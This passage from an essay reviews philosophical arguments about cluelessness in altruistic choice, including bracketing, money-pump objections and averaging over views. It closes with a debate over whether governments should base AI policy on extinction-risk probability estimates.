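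Chappell would count not starting a nuclear war among the clear cases. DiGiovanni replies that we can't see which of two actions has better total consequences the way we can see which of two sticks is longer. We have to add up the consequences, so a belief about the total is only as well justified as our beliefs about the individual consequences.

This lack of experience explains why our horror at nuclear war is poor evidence about its total consequences. But people also expect a nuclear war to do more harm than good because its harms are enormous and well understood, while the supposed benefits to later generations are speculative. DiGiovanni has to argue that the speculative effects are so large that this difference in evidence doesn't settle the comparison. *Should you go with your best guess?* concedes that such results are counterintuitive, but suggests blaming the enormous ambition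 of counting every consequence rather than the decision rule.

### Can someone exploit an altruist who can't compare?

Economists usually assume that people can rank all their options, partly because someone who can't may make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Suppose the altruist is campaigning for the improved regulation. A colleague persuades her to stop, which seems fine because she can't say that the regulation is better than nothing. Another colleague then persuades her to campaign for the original regulation, which also seems fine because she can't say that it's worse than nothing. She now supports a regulation that is definitely 0.01 worse than the one she started with.

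Her colleagues could repeat this with slightly worse versions. After 25 rounds, she could be campaigning for a regulation worth between −0.54 and +0.01, though none of her choices looked wrong to her at the time.

DiGiovanni points out that this argument relies on decision-tree separability, which here means that she should ignore the options she has given up. He finds this principle much less plausible than his own premises. If she remembers that she could have had the improved regulation, she can refuse to support a worse one. She is also never obliged to switch, because when she can't compare two options, she may take either.

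This works well for one person with a good memory. A foundation whose staff change every few years might drop a good programme and later fund a worse one, so it has a practical reason to keep records and stick to plans. But the foundation can't learn which options are better from the threat of exploitation. It would be just as safe from exploitation if it consistently ranked every regulation below doing nothing, or consistently ranked every regulation above doing nothing.

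### Setting aside what you can't judge

The altruist who ignored everything after ten years got a clear answer. Aitchison (2026), in *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, defends a similar approach with the example of a £1,000 donation to a malaria charity. The cost to the donor is a modest reason against donating, and good evidence that such charities prevent children's deaths is a strong reason in favour. The child may grow up to eat many animals, which could be a very strong reason against, but nobody knows how strong. Aitchison accepts that we may remain clueless about the overall answer. He argues that the reason to save the child still stands, and that a merely imaginable harm doesn't cancel it.

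A commenter on Aitchison's essay showed that the conclusion depends on how you group the effects. If you put the children in one group and all animals in another, you can set the animals aside and conclude that the donation is good. But you could also put the animals these children will eat in one group and everything else, including the children, in the other. If you can't judge the second group overall, you set the children aside and conclude that the donation is bad.

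One way to avoid this is to consider each person separately. Philosophers call ignoring effects you can't judge "bracketing". The pseudonymous author Impartial Partially defends a version in which you ignore everyone for whom you can't tell which option is better, and decide by the effects on everyone else. The author argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so if one person would clearly lose from an action and you can't tell how anyone else would fare, you shouldn't disregard that person's loss for the sake of a total across everyone.

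This grouping is less arbitrary than the others, and DiGiovanni wrote in the judges' comments that the essay had moved him towards this version of bracketing. But he doubts that it will help anyone decide what to do. The malaria donation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we can't judge the balance. Andreas Mogensen, another judge, noted that the method also depends on how you identify the same person across different possible futures.

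*A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) describes a natural response to DiGiovanni's argument. If he is right, we have no reason to choose one action over another, so we lose nothing by assuming he is wrong. This doesn't work if the altruist averages over the two possibilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that he is wrong and the regulation is worth +0.02, and a 90% chance that the best estimate anyone can give is a range from −0.3 to +0.25. The average runs from −0.268 to +0.227, which still includes zero, so she still can't tell whether the regulation does more good than harm.

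She could treat the 90% as giving no guidance and base her decision on the 10%. But as Crisford notes, DiGiovanni answers that we have other reasons for acting, and that we should decide by those if impartial altruism gives no guidance. DiGiovanni's *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025) extends bracketing from effects to moral views. Another essay in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) objects that this only moves the problem, because you then need a rule for dividing up the views.

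DiGiovanni suggests that altruists who set aside effects they can't judge should arguably work on problems whose results they can see soon. Those who still make a best guess about such effects have to include as many considerations about other universes and alien civilisations as they can, however strange. He thinks supporters of reducing extinction risk have rarely done this carefully enough.

### Public policy

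Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their objection is partly about legitimacy. A government that wants to stop companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download has to justify the restriction to the people who would lose out, and it can't do so with a number that nobody can explain. They don't object to companies and other private decision makers using such estimates.

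Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about officials using estimates of extinction risk in cost-benefit calculations. A 1% risk means about 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means about 800,000. The first figure could justify drastic measures such as halting AI development, and we have no good way to choose between the two. People also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call people optimists only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

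Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people can't avoid making forecasts by refusing to state them. Anyone who calls a risk "negligible" is making a forecast, but with a word that people understand differently. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, thinks numbers let people see exactly where they disagree and what would change their minds.

She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. A cyberattack that used AI to shut down the American power grid for a day would raise the sceptic's estimate to one in a thousand and the worrier's to 10.2%. The sceptic thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening, and the worrier 80%.

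The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. If there is a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand, the risk today must be at least one in 100,000, ten times what the sceptic said. The worrier's numbers are consistent, provided the worrier would lower the estimate to 9.2% if no attack happened, though consistent numbers can still be badly wrong. Hickman doesn't mention the sceptic's mistake, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had just said "negligible".

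Hickman's best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. In December 2021 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade before 2023. This rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers and magazines were still predicting that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts were useful because they combined scattered information quickly and could change every day. But Russia had invaded Ukraine before, and everyone found out within weeks who was right. Hickman acknowledges that estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on people's worldviews. She thinks identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe helps policymakers more than the final figure does.

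If estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are unreliable, so are confident claims that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader rightly objected that they can't be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. To know that restrictions increase the risk, you would have to predict how companies and governments would respond and how future AI systems would behave, which is at least as hard as estimating the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify doing so, but that principle is not evidence that the danger is small.

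Another reader of their essay pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which it can't learn from the overall probability. If everyone expects governments to deflect any dangerous asteroid, they will put the chance of an impact close to zero, but governments still need to deflect those asteroids. The risk without any precautions is even harder to estimate for AI, because companies already try to make their products controllable.

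We can sometimes make a decision without a reliable probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy costs 1 unit and cuts the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would do 10,000 units of damage. The policy is worth having if the risk is above 0.1%. A government whose reasonable estimates run from 0.3% to 10% can therefore go ahead without choosing among them. If its estimates started at 0.01% instead, it couldn't tell whether the policy was worth having. And if the policy might either cut the risk by a tenth or raise it by a twentieth, no estimate of the risk will settle whether the policy helps.

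Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who challenged their confidence added that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. Requiring companies to report serious accidents might pass both tests, since it would be fairly cheap and would help with both everyday and catastrophic failures. A government that wants to protect the people it is responsible for doesn't need to know how such a rule would affect the far future, though DiGiovanni could say that nobody knows this.
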